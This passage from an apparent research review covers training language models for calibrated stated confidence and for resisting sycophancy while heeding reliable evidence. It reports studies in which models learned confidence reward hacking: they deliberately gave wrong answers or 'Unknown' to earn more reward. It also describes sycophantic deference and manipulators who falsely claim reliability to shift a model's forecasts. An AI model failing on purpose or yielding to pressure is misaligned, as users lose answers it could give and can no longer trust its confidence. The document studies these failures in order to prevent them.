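Most of the improvement came from the reward, not from asking the model to think about uncertainty. Asking the conventionally trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence reduced its error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. Telling the RLCR model to skip that analysis raised its error from 0.03 to 0.09 and cut its token use by more than half.

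### When it pays to fail on purpose

The point for a correct answer is essential. Suppose developers drop it and use only the negative Brier score as the reward. A model with a 30% chance of answering correctly averages −0.21 if it tries to answer correctly and reports 30%. If it gives an answer it knows to be wrong and states zero confidence, it gets 0, the highest possible reward. Even a model with a 95% chance of being right would score slightly higher by giving a wrong answer on purpose.

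Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this effect, which they call confidence reward hacking, in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with a range of rewards on two sets of mathematics problems and two versions of HotpotQA. When the reward was the Brier or logarithmic score alone, accuracy fell to 0.03% or less on all four datasets.

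Adding a point for correctness doesn't help if the calibration penalty is too heavy. If developers double the Brier penalty, an honest attempt earns an average reward of *p*(2*p* − 1), which is negative whenever *p* is below 50%. The model should then try the easy questions and deliberately fail the hard ones. This is roughly what happened on the version of HotpotQA with missing passages. Compared with a correctness-only reward, accuracy fell from 63% to 53% on easy questions, from 43% to 23% on medium ones and from 21% to 10% on hard ones. With a full-strength logarithmic penalty, an honest attempt breaks even at *p* = 65%, and accuracy on the easy questions fell to 20%.

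Some of the responses were "Unknown", with zero confidence. The model had learned to withhold many answers it could have got right. A user might take an "Unknown" for modesty, and sometimes it would be the better reply.

Models don't always exploit a hackable reward. Doubling the penalty drove accuracy almost to zero on one set of mathematics problems but barely changed it on the other. Damani and colleagues had earlier tried hackable rewards and found no clear signs of hacking. Tan and colleagues leave open when a model will learn to exploit such a reward. A developer who sees no hacking on one dataset therefore can't assume that the reward is safe on another.

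The paper defines a reward as non-hackable if it meets three conditions. Stating a higher confidence must increase the reward for a right answer and reduce the reward for a wrong one. The expected reward must be highest when the stated confidence equals the true probability. And an honest model's expected reward must rise with its chance of being right, so that the model always has an incentive to try to answer correctly.

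Their main theorem gives developers a way to check these conditions. It treats the rewards for right and wrong answers as two functions of stated confidence. If the model raises its stated confidence slightly from *c*, the extra reward when it is right and the extra penalty when it is wrong must be in the ratio 1 − *c* to *c*. At 80%, the extra penalty must be four times the extra reward. A model that is right 80% of the time is right four times as often as it is wrong, so the gains and losses cancel and a small change in stated confidence doesn't increase its average reward.

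The theorem also requires that, at the lowest confidence, a right answer earn at least as much reward as a wrong one. The gap between the two rewards determines how much a model gains from being slightly more likely to be right, and this gap is narrowest at the lowest confidence, so checking that point is enough. The plain Brier reward fails because at zero confidence a right answer gets −1 and a wrong one gets 0. The version with the doubled penalty fails by the same amount. RLCR passes, but with no margin, because both answers get 0. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026), which trains models that use tools such as web search, warns that this lack of margin may make learning sensitive to the training data. It proposes a reward that gives right answers at least 1 and wrong answers at most 0.

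A non-hackable reward can still train a model poorly. One of the rewards that Tan and colleagues proved non-hackable behaves like the logarithmic rule at high confidence. The model trained with it solved 33% of the easy problems in one mathematics set, compared with 53% for a model trained with a correctness-only reward. The other non-hackable rewards mostly kept accuracy close to the correctness-only level.

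Proper rules also differ in how heavily they penalize errors in each direction. The Brier rule penalizes a probability that is 20 points too high as much as one that is 20 points too low. Tan and colleagues built some proper rewards that are more lenient toward overconfidence and others toward underconfidence, and the trained models generally leaned in the predicted direction. If training will leave some error, a developer can at least choose its likely direction.

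### The same problem with human participants

Experimental economists face this problem whenever they pay people for a decision and then pay them again for their confidence in it. A participant who is unsure of the answer to a multiple-choice question may earn more by choosing an obviously wrong option and truthfully reporting that it is wrong. The scheme that Danz and colleagues tested would allow this if participants could control the event whose probability they report. A participant who had an 80% chance of being right and reported it honestly would win the prize 84% of the time, while one who deliberately chose a wrong answer and reported a 0% chance of being right would always win.

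Pęski and Stewart (2026), in *Nondistortionary Belief Elicitation*, point out that several well-known experiments gave participants a reason to change how they did a task by also paying them for accurate beliefs about it. In an experiment by Niederle and Vesterlund, participants did arithmetic problems and earned a bonus for correctly guessing their rank in a group of four. When only the top scorer was paid for the arithmetic, a participant who expected to lose could do badly on purpose and guess last place to improve their chance of the bonus. Other experimenters recognized this risk and kept the payments for beliefs small compared with the payments for the task. Limiting the weight on the Brier term does the same thing in training.

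Pęski and Stewart work out which questions an experimenter can pay participants to answer without distorting their original decision. An experimenter can always safely ask what payoff they expect from that decision. If a single question pays a fixed sum for a correct answer, the expected payoff is that sum times the chance of being right, so asking for that chance is also safe. On a longer test that pays for each correct answer, an experimenter can safely ask for the expected score. But no payment scheme can safely elicit the chance that the score exceeds some cutoff, because participants near the cutoff could gain by changing how they answer.

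For the safe questions, they use a version of the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method. The participant states a confidence *c*, and a computer then draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is below *c*, the participant wins a prize if their answer was right. Otherwise they win the prize with a probability equal to the number drawn. When all numbers are equally likely, the chance of winning is

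$$pc + \frac{1-c^2}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\left[p^2 - (c-p)^2\right]$$

The expression in brackets is RLCR's expected reward, so the method economists use to keep people from spoiling their own answers gives the same incentives, up to a scale factor, as the reward Damani and colleagues built for language models.

RLCR asks for confidence in one answer that is either right or wrong. Developers would recreate the cutoff problem if they rewarded a model for each correct statement in a long report and also scored its stated confidence that at least 90% of the statements were correct. They could avoid this by asking for the expected share of correct statements instead.

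### Averaging over different users

A stated probability is useful because people with different stakes can act on it. The importer who can buy a 3,000-euro backup against a 10,000-euro loss should skip it only if the chance of on-time arrival is at least 70%. An importer with a cheaper backup needs a higher chance. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds a training reward from such thresholds.

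The researchers began with a quiz in which a correct answer earned 1 point, "I don't know" earned 0, and a wrong answer lost *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a confidence threshold. At *t* = 0.75 a wrong answer lost 3 points, so answering had a higher expected score than "I don't know" only if the model had more than a 75% chance of being right. The researchers put a randomly chosen threshold in each training prompt and expected the model to say "I don't know" more often as the threshold rose. But how often it did so hardly depended on the threshold, and it said "I don't know" too often even when wrong answers carried no penalty.

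In the second approach, the model always answers and states a confidence *c*, and a program counts the answer as a refusal whenever *c* is below the threshold. The reward is the average over all thresholds, after a rescaling that keeps each penalty finite. If every threshold between 0 and 1 is equally likely, a right answer earns 2*c* − *c*² and a wrong one −*c*², which is the RLCR reward. So RLCR can also be understood as rewarding a model for how useful its stated confidence would be to a user whose tolerance for error is unknown.

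Giving some thresholds more weight produces other proper rules. When Wu and colleagues emphasized thresholds near 0 and 1, they got a version of the logarithmic rule with capped penalties. Tan and colleagues later proved that every non-hackable reward is a weighted average of this kind, plus constants that don't favour wrong answers.

Wu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics problems and measured how much the ratio of right to wrong answers improved when the model could decline to answer. The improvement was 0.81 on a log scale, compared with 0.21 for OpenAI's much larger GPT-5. Each model's score is relative to its own ratio when it answers everything, so this doesn't mean the small model was right more often. On a set of factual questions, which it had not trained on, the small model's calibration error was similar to those of Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro,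 although it knew far fewer of the answers. A model's ability to tell when it is likely to be wrong therefore seems partly separate from its knowledge of the answers.

### Why stated confidence stays high

In reinforcement learning, a model learns only from responses it produces, and most models rarely state low confidence. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* and found that they stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses, even though many of their answers were wrong.

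Suppose a model gives four wrong answers to a hard question, each with a stated confidence of 95%. All four get the same reward of −0.90, so the group gives GRPO no training signal. Wang and colleagues proved more generally that the push training gives to a confidence level is proportional to how often the model already states it. A level the model almost never states therefore gets almost no push, however good it would be.

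Training Qwen3-8B with RLCR reduced its calibration error, but its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than before. The model had moved its confidence among a few familiar high values until the average was about right. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. This is a version of the failure in which a forecaster gives every claim the same probability and remains calibrated overall.

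Two other studies report similar results. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter model's average stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 over 437 steps of RLCR-style training, while its accuracy varied between 0.69 and 0.81. The researchers had done little to tune these runs, so a better setup might have worked. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) found that on programming problems, models trained with RLCR still used a few confidence values for right and wrong answers alike. It proposes directly training a separate numerical output for confidence instead of treating confidence as text. That could work well for software that reads the output, but it would leave the number in the model's written reply untrained.

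Wang and colleagues kept the text but changed the model that reinforcement learning starts from. They first had the model answer each training question 50 times and gave each response a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the response's own result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If the model was right 40% of the time, its right answers got a target of 70% and its wrong ones 20%, so the average across all 50 responses was still 40%. They then fine-tuned the model on equal numbers of examples at every target value, to get it used to stating low confidence as well as high. They trained it to copy the reasoning only from correct responses. Starting from this model improved calibration and the separation of right from wrong answers for all five reinforcement learning methods they tried.

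*ConfTuner* avoids sampling numbers altogether. After the model has answered, the method takes the probability *q<sub>i</sub>* that the model gives to each whole number *i* from 0 to 100 as its stated confidence. The loss, called the tokenized Brier score, is the average Brier score over all of them:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{100} q_i\left(y - \frac{i}{100}\right)^2$$

Here *y* is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. If the model is equally likely to state 90% or 50% and the answer is wrong, the loss is half of 0.81 plus half of 0.25, or 0.53. The average loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number closest to its true chance of being right. ConfTuner requires only whether each answer was correct, not the success rates that Lin and colleagues' method uses. The loss is applied to the stated number after the answer is fixed, so it doesn't reward the model for making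 the answer worse.

Training with ConfTuner on HotpotQA reduced Llama-3.1-8B's calibration error on that dataset from 0.48 to 0.04, and its average error on four other datasets from 0.23 to 0.13. Qwen2.5-7B's error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.63 to 0.42. ConfTuner doesn't depend on which confidence numbers the model happens to sample, but the training signal for each number is still proportional to the probability the model currently gives it. A model that starts out nearly certain of one number can therefore change slowly, which may partly explain Qwen's smaller improvement.

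### Accuracy and later refinements

In theory, adding the Brier term does not reduce accuracy, but in later experiments it often did. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that RLCR roughly halved overconfidence on a set of competition mathematics problems compared with ordinary training. Accuracy on those problems fell from 40.0% to 32.8%, and accuracy on programming problems fell from 32.0% to 26.7%. The paper proposes training the answer and the confidence with separate objectives. The theorem about RLCR describes the best possible behaviour under the reward, which a small model trained for a limited time may never reach.

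*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) found smaller losses on mathematics for two Qwen models (2.0 and 0.6 percentage points) and a larger one for a Llama model (7.4 points). All of the RLCR-trained models were still poorly calibrated on unfamiliar types of question, with errors between 0.20 and 0.28, compared with about 0.5 without the Brier term.

Lee and Lee's own method has the model state a second number, its confidence that its reasoning is sound. When the answer is right, the model loses reward if the two numbers differ. When the answer is wrong, it loses reward for stating high confidence in its reasoning. With Qwen3-8B, this lowered the error on unfamiliar questions from 0.22 to 0.17 and recovered some accuracy.

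The added penalties, however, make the reward improper. If both have a weight of 1 and the model has a 50% chance of being right, its expected reward is highest when it states 40%. Some of the improvement may therefore come from lowering all of an overconfident model's stated probabilities. That can't be the whole explanation, because confidence also became better at separating right answers from wrong ones, and a uniform reduction wouldn't do that. But the same reward would encourage a model that was already well calibrated to understate its confidence.

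*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extended RLCR to several answers at once. For instance, the model lists three possible diagnoses for a patient, with probabilities of 40% for tuberculosis and 30% each for pneumonia and bronchitis. The reward is the number of correct answers minus the average Brier score. On a medical dataset in which several diagnoses could be acceptable, the lists contained 0.77 correct diagnoses on average, compared with 0.65 when an ordinary RLCR model answered three separate times. But the first diagnosis on the list was correct 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the ordinary RLCR model's single answers. The method is therefore more useful to a doctor deciding what else to test for than to one who wants a single best guess.

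### No one objects in the tests

RLCR, ConfTuner and the rewards that Tan and colleagues compared were all tested on questions with known answers, and nobody in those tests disputed what the model said. The models were small, mostly with 2 to 14 billion parameters. They rated their own answers, whereas users often want a probability for a claim of their own, such as that a shipment will arrive by Friday, which no program can grade until then.

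No published study appears to have trained a model's stated confidence with a proper scoring rule and then measured it after a user objected. The nearest evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, whose models had no such training and mostly became worse calibrated after a persuasive message. To address this, they trained a small separate network on both turns of the conversation to estimate, from the model's internal activity, the chance that its current answer is right. For Llama-3.1-8B on trivia questions, the network's second-turn calibration error was 2 percentage points, compared with 42 for the model's stated confidence.

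That result suggests the model still contains information about whether it has just abandoned a correct answer. But the language model itself did not change, so its stated confidence was as unreliable as before. An accurate second number would also not show that the model had resisted the pressure, since the model could drop a correct answer and then give the replacement a suitably low probability.

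The tests also leave out evidence that arrives later in a conversation. In Tran's dialogues, when a model kept a wrong answer after being asked again, new evidence corrected it only if that evidence contained the right answer. RLCR might improve on that, or it might produce a model that is well calibrated on the first turn but as easy to talk into changing its answer as any other. If every training example ends with the first answer, the reward never depends on what the model does when a user objects.

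## What the training conversations must contain

Developers could add objections to the training conversations and score the confidence the model states afterward. With a proper scoring rule, a model gets the best average score by stating the probability that its answer is right, given everything in the prompt. That probability depends on which answers the users in the training data object to. If they object more often when the answer is wrong, the model scores best by lowering its confidence after an objection. If they object to right and wrong answers equally often, it scores best by keeping its confidence the same.

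### Who objects, and to what

Suppose a model's answers are right 80% of the time, and simulated users object to 60% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones. Out of 100 answers, they object to 16 right ones and 12 wrong ones, so the best report after an objection is

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.6} = \frac{0.16}{0.28} \approx 0.57$$

When the users stay silent, 64 of the remaining 72 answers are right, and the best report is 0.89.

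After the model's release, a user who objects to everything talks to it. This user's objections contain no information, so the model should stay at 0.80, but it states 0.57, as it learned to do when a user objects. The lower number was correct for the users in the training data, so neither the scoring rule nor the training failed.

Developers who write simulated users choose these rates, whether or not they realize it. For a model that is right 80% of the time, different choices lead to very different reports:

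| Objections in the training data | Share of right answers disputed | Share of wrong answers disputed | Best report after an objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users are somewhat informed | 20% | 60% | 57% |
| Users object at random | 30% | 30% | 80% |
| Users dispute only wrong answers | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Users dispute only right answers | 30% | 0% | 100% |
| Half the users are somewhat informed, half object to everything | 60% | 80% | 75% |

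A developer who only wants to teach a model to stand firm might have users dispute only correct answers. In those conversations an objection proves that the answer was right, so the model's best response is to become completely confident. Random objections avoid this problem, but they teach the model to ignore users who know something. For example, the model will keep its stated probability at 80% after an informed objection that should lower it to 57%.

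With a mixture of users, the model can do better than stating 75% to everyone who objects if the prompt contains some clue about who is objecting. It can then state 57% to the informed users and 80% to the habitual objectors. But this improves the average Brier score on disputed answers only from 0.188 to 0.179, so the model could easily fail to learn the distinction unless the training data contain many cases in which the clue matters.

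### The form of the objection and the reply

Training must also score the turn after an objection separately. Zhang and colleagues trained two versions of their small confidence-estimating network on conversations with persuasive messages. One learned to match its confidence to the model's accuracy on each turn, and the other to the model's accuracy pooled over all turns. For Llama-3.1-8B on trivia questions, the calibration error on the second turn was 2 percentage points with separate targets and 21 with pooled targets.

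Objections should also vary in whether they include an answer and whether that answer is correct. Tran separated the effect of objecting from the effect of any answer the user supplied. Supplying the correct answer fixed at least four times as many errors as asking again or agreeing did, while supplying a plausible wrong answer turned many right answers into wrong ones. The training data needs both correct and incorrect suggestions, because a model trained on only one kind would do best by always accepting or always rejecting them without examining them.

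The model also needs room to think before it replies. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, gave small open models multiple-choice questions and then asked, without giving a reason, whether they were sure. Qwen3-4B answered 66% of one set correctly at first. When its reply was limited to 96 tokens, it abandoned 8% of its right answers and corrected 12% of its wrong ones, and its accuracy fell by about a point. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, it abandoned 14% and corrected 43%, and its accuracy rose by almost six points.

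Whether such a challenge helps depends on how often the model was right initially. If the model corrects a fraction *c* of its wrong answers and abandons a fraction *k* of its right ones, its accuracy rises only if it started below *c*/(*c* + *k*). For Qwen3-4B with long replies, that break-even point is 76%. OLMo-2 7B, tested on another set of questions, started slightly above its own break-even point and its accuracy fell by about one percentage point, though this was within the margin of error.

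Lee's results are more encouraging than Tran's, in which objections that didn't supply an answer rarely led to a correction. Lee's questions listed the right answer among the options, which makes it easier to find on a second look. Still, if training cuts replies short, any benefit of reconsidering won't show up. With longer replies, an objection that contains no information may lead the model to a better answer, and a proper score would then reward the model for stating more confidence in that answer.

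### Opinions that carry no information

Researchers have previously trained models on prompts that contain uninformative opinions. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, turned examples from 17 public language datasets into true and false claims, such as the claim that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment. They then fine-tuned Google's Flan-PaLM models on prompts in which a user agreed or disagreed with a claim, but the correct response depended only on whether the claim was true.

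Before this training, the models endorsed absurd sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446 if the user did. When the prompt contained no opinion, all but the smallest model rejected them almost every time. After the training, the larger models rejected the sums whatever the user believed, even though the new training data contained no arithmetic. The smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, instead agreed with every false sum.

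The users in the training prompts were professors with doctorates in linguistics, and the prompts presented every claim as a claim about linguistics. The data therefore taught the models to give no weight to experts' opinions about their own subject. The main tests couldn't reveal any harm from this because they used incorrect sums and questions without a correct answer, and a model can do well on both by ignoring users' opinions.

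Wei and colleagues also had to remove claims that a model misjudged when the prompt contained no opinion. If a model can't tell whether a claim is true, the required answer seems to agree with the user at random, and the model may learn to answer randomly whenever a user expresses a view. Without this filter, a 62-billion-parameter model behaved erratically on the sums. A proper score should reduce the problem, because a model that can't judge a claim could state 50% whatever the user thinks.

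Training models to be sceptical of users indiscriminately can make them reject correct answers. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) describes an experiment on 1,000 questions that models had answered wrongly, in which the prompt then included the correct answer as a user's tentative suggestion. Models trained to be sceptical of users accepted the correction only 8.2% of the time in one test and 6.7% in another. Three models trained with the paper's own method accepted it 65% to 80% of the time.

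### Practice at being persuaded

One improvement is to train on good and bad persuasion together. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) had two small models debate trivia questions. At each turn, a model wrote several replies under different instructions, such as to resist the other model or accept its view, so each debate branched into a tree. A reply earned a point if its answer was correct, plus all the points earned by the replies that followed from it.

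The researchers then compared replies to the same message and used DPO to make the higher-scoring ones more likely. In some pairs the better reply rejected a wrong suggestion, and in others it accepted a right one. Rejections were more common, so they discarded some of them to balance the two. They tested Llama-3.1-70B on held-out debates in which half the suggestions were right:

| Training | Kept a right answer | Accepted a correction | Average |
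|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Resisting only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| Accepting only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| Balanced | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

Training only on resistance didn't even help the model keep its right answers, and in some runs the model learned to refuse to answer. When a user doubted the answer without giving a reason, the untrained model's accuracy fell from 73% to 40%, while the accuracy of the model given balanced training stayed at 73%.

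Stengel-Eskin and colleagues examined how a smaller model with balanced training decided when to switch answers. They could predict 96% of its decisions from the probabilities it gave to its own answer and to the alternative. How confident each side sounded made no significant difference. The model had apparently learned to choose the answer it found more plausible.

That suits trivia, because a model can often recognize a right answer that it failed to produce. It is less useful when the other person knows something the model doesn't. If the importer says that a customs officer has just cleared the shipment, the model can't check the claim against its own knowledge. It has to judge how reliable the source is, which the debates didn't require.

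Training pairs can also let a model tell pressure from evidence by appearance alone. When Ma and colleagues tested their jointly trained models, the pressure was "I think the answer is" followed by a wrong answer, and the evidence was a reference note. A model could do well on both by changing its answer whenever it is given a note, but it would then accept a misleading note as readily as an accurate one.

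### Separate rewards for resisting and updating

A model that gives a user a wrong answer may have yielded to pressure or ignored the evidence. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward with a separate term for each failure. A language model wrote two opposing positions on each question and a short body of evidence for each position. One question was whether governments should introduce a universal basic income. The evidence in favour included a Finnish trial in which recipients reported higher wellbeing and kept working, and the evidence against included an estimate that such programmes reduce the supply of labour by 10–15%.

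The user always spoke in favour, as a student, an economist or a Nobel laureate. Three users and two bodies of evidence give six prompts, and the user contradicts the evidence in half of them. The researchers also recorded the model's answer to each body of evidence without the pressure of a user's opinion, as a counterfactual reference. They used a question only if a classifier judged that its two reference answers contradicted each other, and collected 800 such questions in mathematics, physics, politics and general opinion.

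During training, the classifier compares each response with the matching reference and estimates two probabilities: that the reference implies the response, and that it contradicts it. The pressure resistance term is 1 minus the probability of contradiction, and the context fidelity term is the probability of implication. When the evidence opposes the user, a position consistency term adds the probability of implication minus the probability of contradiction. A penalty subtracts one point for hedging and also subtracts the probability that the user's opinion implies the response. For mathematics and physics, a fifth term measures correctness with the same calculation as context fidelity.

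Here is how the first four terms might work when a laureate argues for a basic income and the evidence is against it. The probabilities are invented, and all terms have equal weight.

| Response | Pressure resistance | Context fidelity | Position consistency | Agreement penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the laureate | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.85 | −0.90 | −1.60 |
| Says both sides have a point | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.00 | −1.05 | −0.05 |
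| Follows the evidence | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | −0.05 | 2.65 |

The evasive response contradicts nothing, so it scores nearly full marks for resisting pressure, but the other reward terms keep its total far below that of the response that follows the evidence. One flaw is that the agreement penalty still applies when the evidence supports the user, so a correct response loses reward for agreeing.

After fine-tuning models on their own reference answers, Mohsin and colleagues trained them with GRPO on this reward. Averaged over seven models, the share of responses that kept the reference position under pressure rose from 96.1% to 97.2% on factual questions and from 94.2% to 96.6% on opinion questions. The high starting rates left little room to improve. The effect was larger on a separate benchmark with prompts unlike those in training. When a prompt suggested a wrong answer, five models gave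 way 69% to 80% of the time before training and 53% to 64% afterward.

Removing one term at a time mostly worsened the behaviour that term was meant to control. The drift between responses to the student and to the laureate rose from 0.03 to 0.15 without the term for pressure resistance, and a score for empty agreement rose from 0 to 0.29 without the penalty.

The evidence that the models also became more responsive to context is harder to interpret. The measures rely on the same classifier as the reward, so a model could improve them by exploiting the classifier's mistakes. The paper also defines its "context faithfulness" score inconsistently. It treats a higher score as better in the main results, but as a fault when explaining a check with artificial responses. In that check, responses that always agreed with the user scored 0.75, and responses that perfectly resisted pressure scored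 almost zero.

The design is also limited because it counts both the laureate's opinion and the student's as pressure, so the model never gains anything by treating them differently. In real conversations, a laureate in economics probably knows more about a basic income than a student does.

### When the labels leave out reliability

In *Resist, Update, Reject*, Yang and Yeung (2026) examined what happens when training ignores how reliable a source is. They reused the episodes from their earlier witness benchmark, where the correct probability is known, and had someone contradict the model's answer in three situations. The model should keep its answer when a user merely insists, change it when a reliable source disagrees, and keep it when the source is right only half the time.

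The usual training pairs favour keeping the answer after bare insistence and changing it after testimony, whether or not the witness is reliable. If unreliable witnesses replaced the reliable ones while the prompts and preferred responses stayed the same, the training loss would not change for any model. Minimizing that loss therefore can't teach a model which witnesses to believe. Yang and Yeung call such an objective non-identifying.

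They trained Qwen2.5-7B with different weights on the updating examples and measured all three behaviours:

| Weight on updating | Accepts a reliable source | Rejects an uninformative source | Resists insistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67% | 52% | 16% |
| 0 | 0% | 85% | 68% |
| 0.1 | 25% | 83% | 71% |
| 0.25 | 25% | 82% | 65% |
| 0.5 | 54% | 30% | 56% |
| 1 | 83% | 3% | 36% |
| 2 | 97% | 0% | 31% |

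If a model follows both witnesses equally often, whatever their reliability, its acceptance and rejection rates add up to 100%. The untrained model's rates add up to 119%, so it could tell the witnesses apart somewhat. Training largely removed that ability, as the trained models' rates add up to between 84% and 108%. Raising the weight therefore made the models more deferential without making them much more discerning.

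The argument about labels shows only that the training gave the model no reason to keep or improve the ability; it doesn't predict that loss. Yang and Yeung blame the loss on the training objective, not on the particular model, but they ran this comparison only on Qwen2.5-7B. In their earlier paper, they reported a more extreme case, in which a model fine-tuned only to resist insistence held firm every time, even when the insistence was phrased in new ways, but updated correctly just 1% of the time, compared with 88% without the fine-tuning.

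Much stronger models show a similar link between resisting users and ignoring good sources. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested four frontier models on multiple-choice questions by suggesting an answer that differed from the model's own. Half of the suggestions were correct. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of the suggestions when they came from the user and 27% when they came from a source such as a textbook or an expert. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% from the user and 98% from such sources. Opus 5 was much less sycophantic, but it also rejected many corrections it should have accepted.

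Differences in how firmly the two models held their first answers could explain that comparison, but the same pattern appeared within single models. System prompts that warned against deferring to the user made the models defer less to the user and also follow credible sources less. The two effects had a correlation of 0.87.

### Putting reliability into the training pairs

Yang and Yeung's remedy is new training data in which the right response depends on the source's reliability. A source contradicts the model and states its own probability *r* of being correct. The preferred response is to change the answer only if *r* is greater than *p*, the prior probability that the earlier evidence gives to the model's answer. This is the threshold Bayes' rule implies.

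They varied both numbers, with priors of about 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. A source with a reliability of 75% should change the model's answer if the prior is 70% but not if it is 80%. The model therefore can't succeed by memorizing which reliabilities to trust. They used DPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on these pairs, and compared it with several alternatives:

| Training | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 64% |
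| None, but the prompt states the rule | 72% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses | 50% |
| DPO | 84% |
| DPO, with "keep" and "change" examples from different episodes | 80% |
| IPO, another preference optimization method | 86% |

A model that never changed its answer would be right 58% of the time if all the combinations of priors and reliabilities used in training were equally common, so 84% is a substantial gain but far from perfect. Accuracy was similar on newly generated episodes, at 86%. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 87% over three training runs, although one run reached only 74%.

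It is puzzling that supervised fine-tuning failed, because the preferred responses demonstrated the rule, and a model that imitated them perfectly would follow it. Yang and Yeung's controls show that the training method mattered in their setting, but not why.

The trained model needed a more reliable source to change its answer when its prior was stronger, as it should, but the reliability it needed rose too little. Averaged over three runs, it changed its answer at a stated reliability of about 75% when its prior was 60%, and about 89% when its prior was 90%. The threshold was therefore too high for the weaker prior and roughly right for the stronger one.

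After training, the model also gave more weight to a source's stated accuracy than to its status. When a senior expert's accuracy on similar cases was said to be 50%, the model kept its answer 85% of the time, compared with 44% before training. It followed an anonymous commenter with an accuracy of 90% less often than it should have.

The skill depended on how the prompt expressed reliability. Training used only decimals, such as 0.75, and the model made the right decision 66% of the time with decimals that had not appeared in training. It was right 81% of the time when the prompt used percentages, but only 43% of the time, worse than a coin toss, when the prompt gave the same information as frequencies, such as "correct on about 3 of 4 comparable cases". Ordinary users usually mention that they work at the port or that a friend told them, rather than giving a figure, and Yang and Yeung leave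 open whether the method would work with such clues.

The reward is also too coarse for stated probabilities, because it depends only on whether the model keeps or changes its answer. If the prior is 80% and a source with a reliability of 70% disagrees, the model should keep its answer but lower its confidence to 63%. Staying at 80% would get the same reward. With a proper score on the same conversations, stating 63% would have the highest expected reward. Developers wouldn't have to work out that figure for each prompt, but they would have to make sure that sources described as 70% reliable were right 70% of the time in the training data.

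### A source that lies about its reliability

Once a model has learned to act on stated reliability, a manipulator can change its forecast by falsely claiming to be reliable, without having to insist repeatedly. Suppose someone who knows nothing about the shipment disputes the chatbot's 80% forecast and claims to be right 95% of the time. If the chatbot accepts the claim, it will multiply its odds of 4 to 1 by 5/95 and lower its forecast to 17%.

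Yang and Yeung tested this weakness by adding an independent audit that contradicted the source's claim about itself. The untrained model correctly followed the audit 46% of the time, and the trained model 25%. When they moved the audit closer to the point of decision, the trained model followed it 56% of the time, but its decisions then had almost no relation to reliability. Every claim in the training data had been accurate, so nothing in it taught the model that a source might misreport its own record.

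Existing models can be misled in the same way without special training. When Shapira and colleagues told frontier models that a source had answered a larger share of past questions correctly, the models followed its false claims more often.

Training data that include sources who lie about their reliability would help. If half of the sources claiming 95% reliability really have it and the other half are right only half the time, together they are right 72.5% of the time. A model that forecasts 80% should then lower its forecast to 60% when one of these sources disputes it. Training on such data with a proper score would teach the model how much to discount the claim of 95% reliability.

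However, the discount is right only while the share of liars stays the same. If the claim still moves the model by 20 points, manipulators have a reason to keep making it, and more of them may do so. Once 90% of the sources claiming 95% reliability are liars, the best report is 77%, and an honest expert with an excellent record can hardly move the model. Developers would have to keep updating the training data, and each update would reduce honest experts' influence.

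A better signal is one that the source can't write, such as a record of past accuracy that the operator keeps, or the output of a tool the model itself calls. Yang and Yeung suggest adding training examples in which audits and claims conflict, which would give the model a reason to prefer the audit. The model would also have to distinguish the real signal from a user's description of it. In Shapira and colleagues' tests, most of the frontier models followed a wrong answer nearly as often when the user said a lookup tool had returned it as when the tool actually returned it.

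## Training a model to ignore the pressure

The methods in the previous section require someone to decide how the model should respond to an objection, or at least to know which answers are right. Consistency training uses the model's own behaviour as the target. Developers take a question, called the clean prompt, and add a cue that should make no difference, such as "I think the answer is B". They then train the model to treat both versions alike. If a model gives the shipment an 80% chance when nobody disagrees, it should still give 80% after the importer complains.

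Developers only have to be sure that the cue contains no evidence, not whether a stated probability such as 80% is correct. This is easy when they write the cue themselves and hard when a real user does. Consistency here means giving the same probability when one question is asked in two ways. It doesn't cover whether a model's forecasts for logically related questions agree.

### Four things to match

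Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) matches the model's text. The model first answers the clean prompt, and its response *y* becomes the target for the prompt with the cue. The loss is

$$-\log P(y \mid \text{prompt with cue})$$

Suppose the model answered A to the clean prompt, and the cue lowers its probability of answering A to 30%. The loss is then 1.20, and it falls to 0.11 once training brings that probability back to 90%. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024) introduced the method and tested it on nine kinds of bias. Training on one kind also reduced the other eight. But developers can't always write the unbiased version of the prompt that the method requires. For example, a model may favour options in a certain position, and developers can't write a list of options without putting them in some order.

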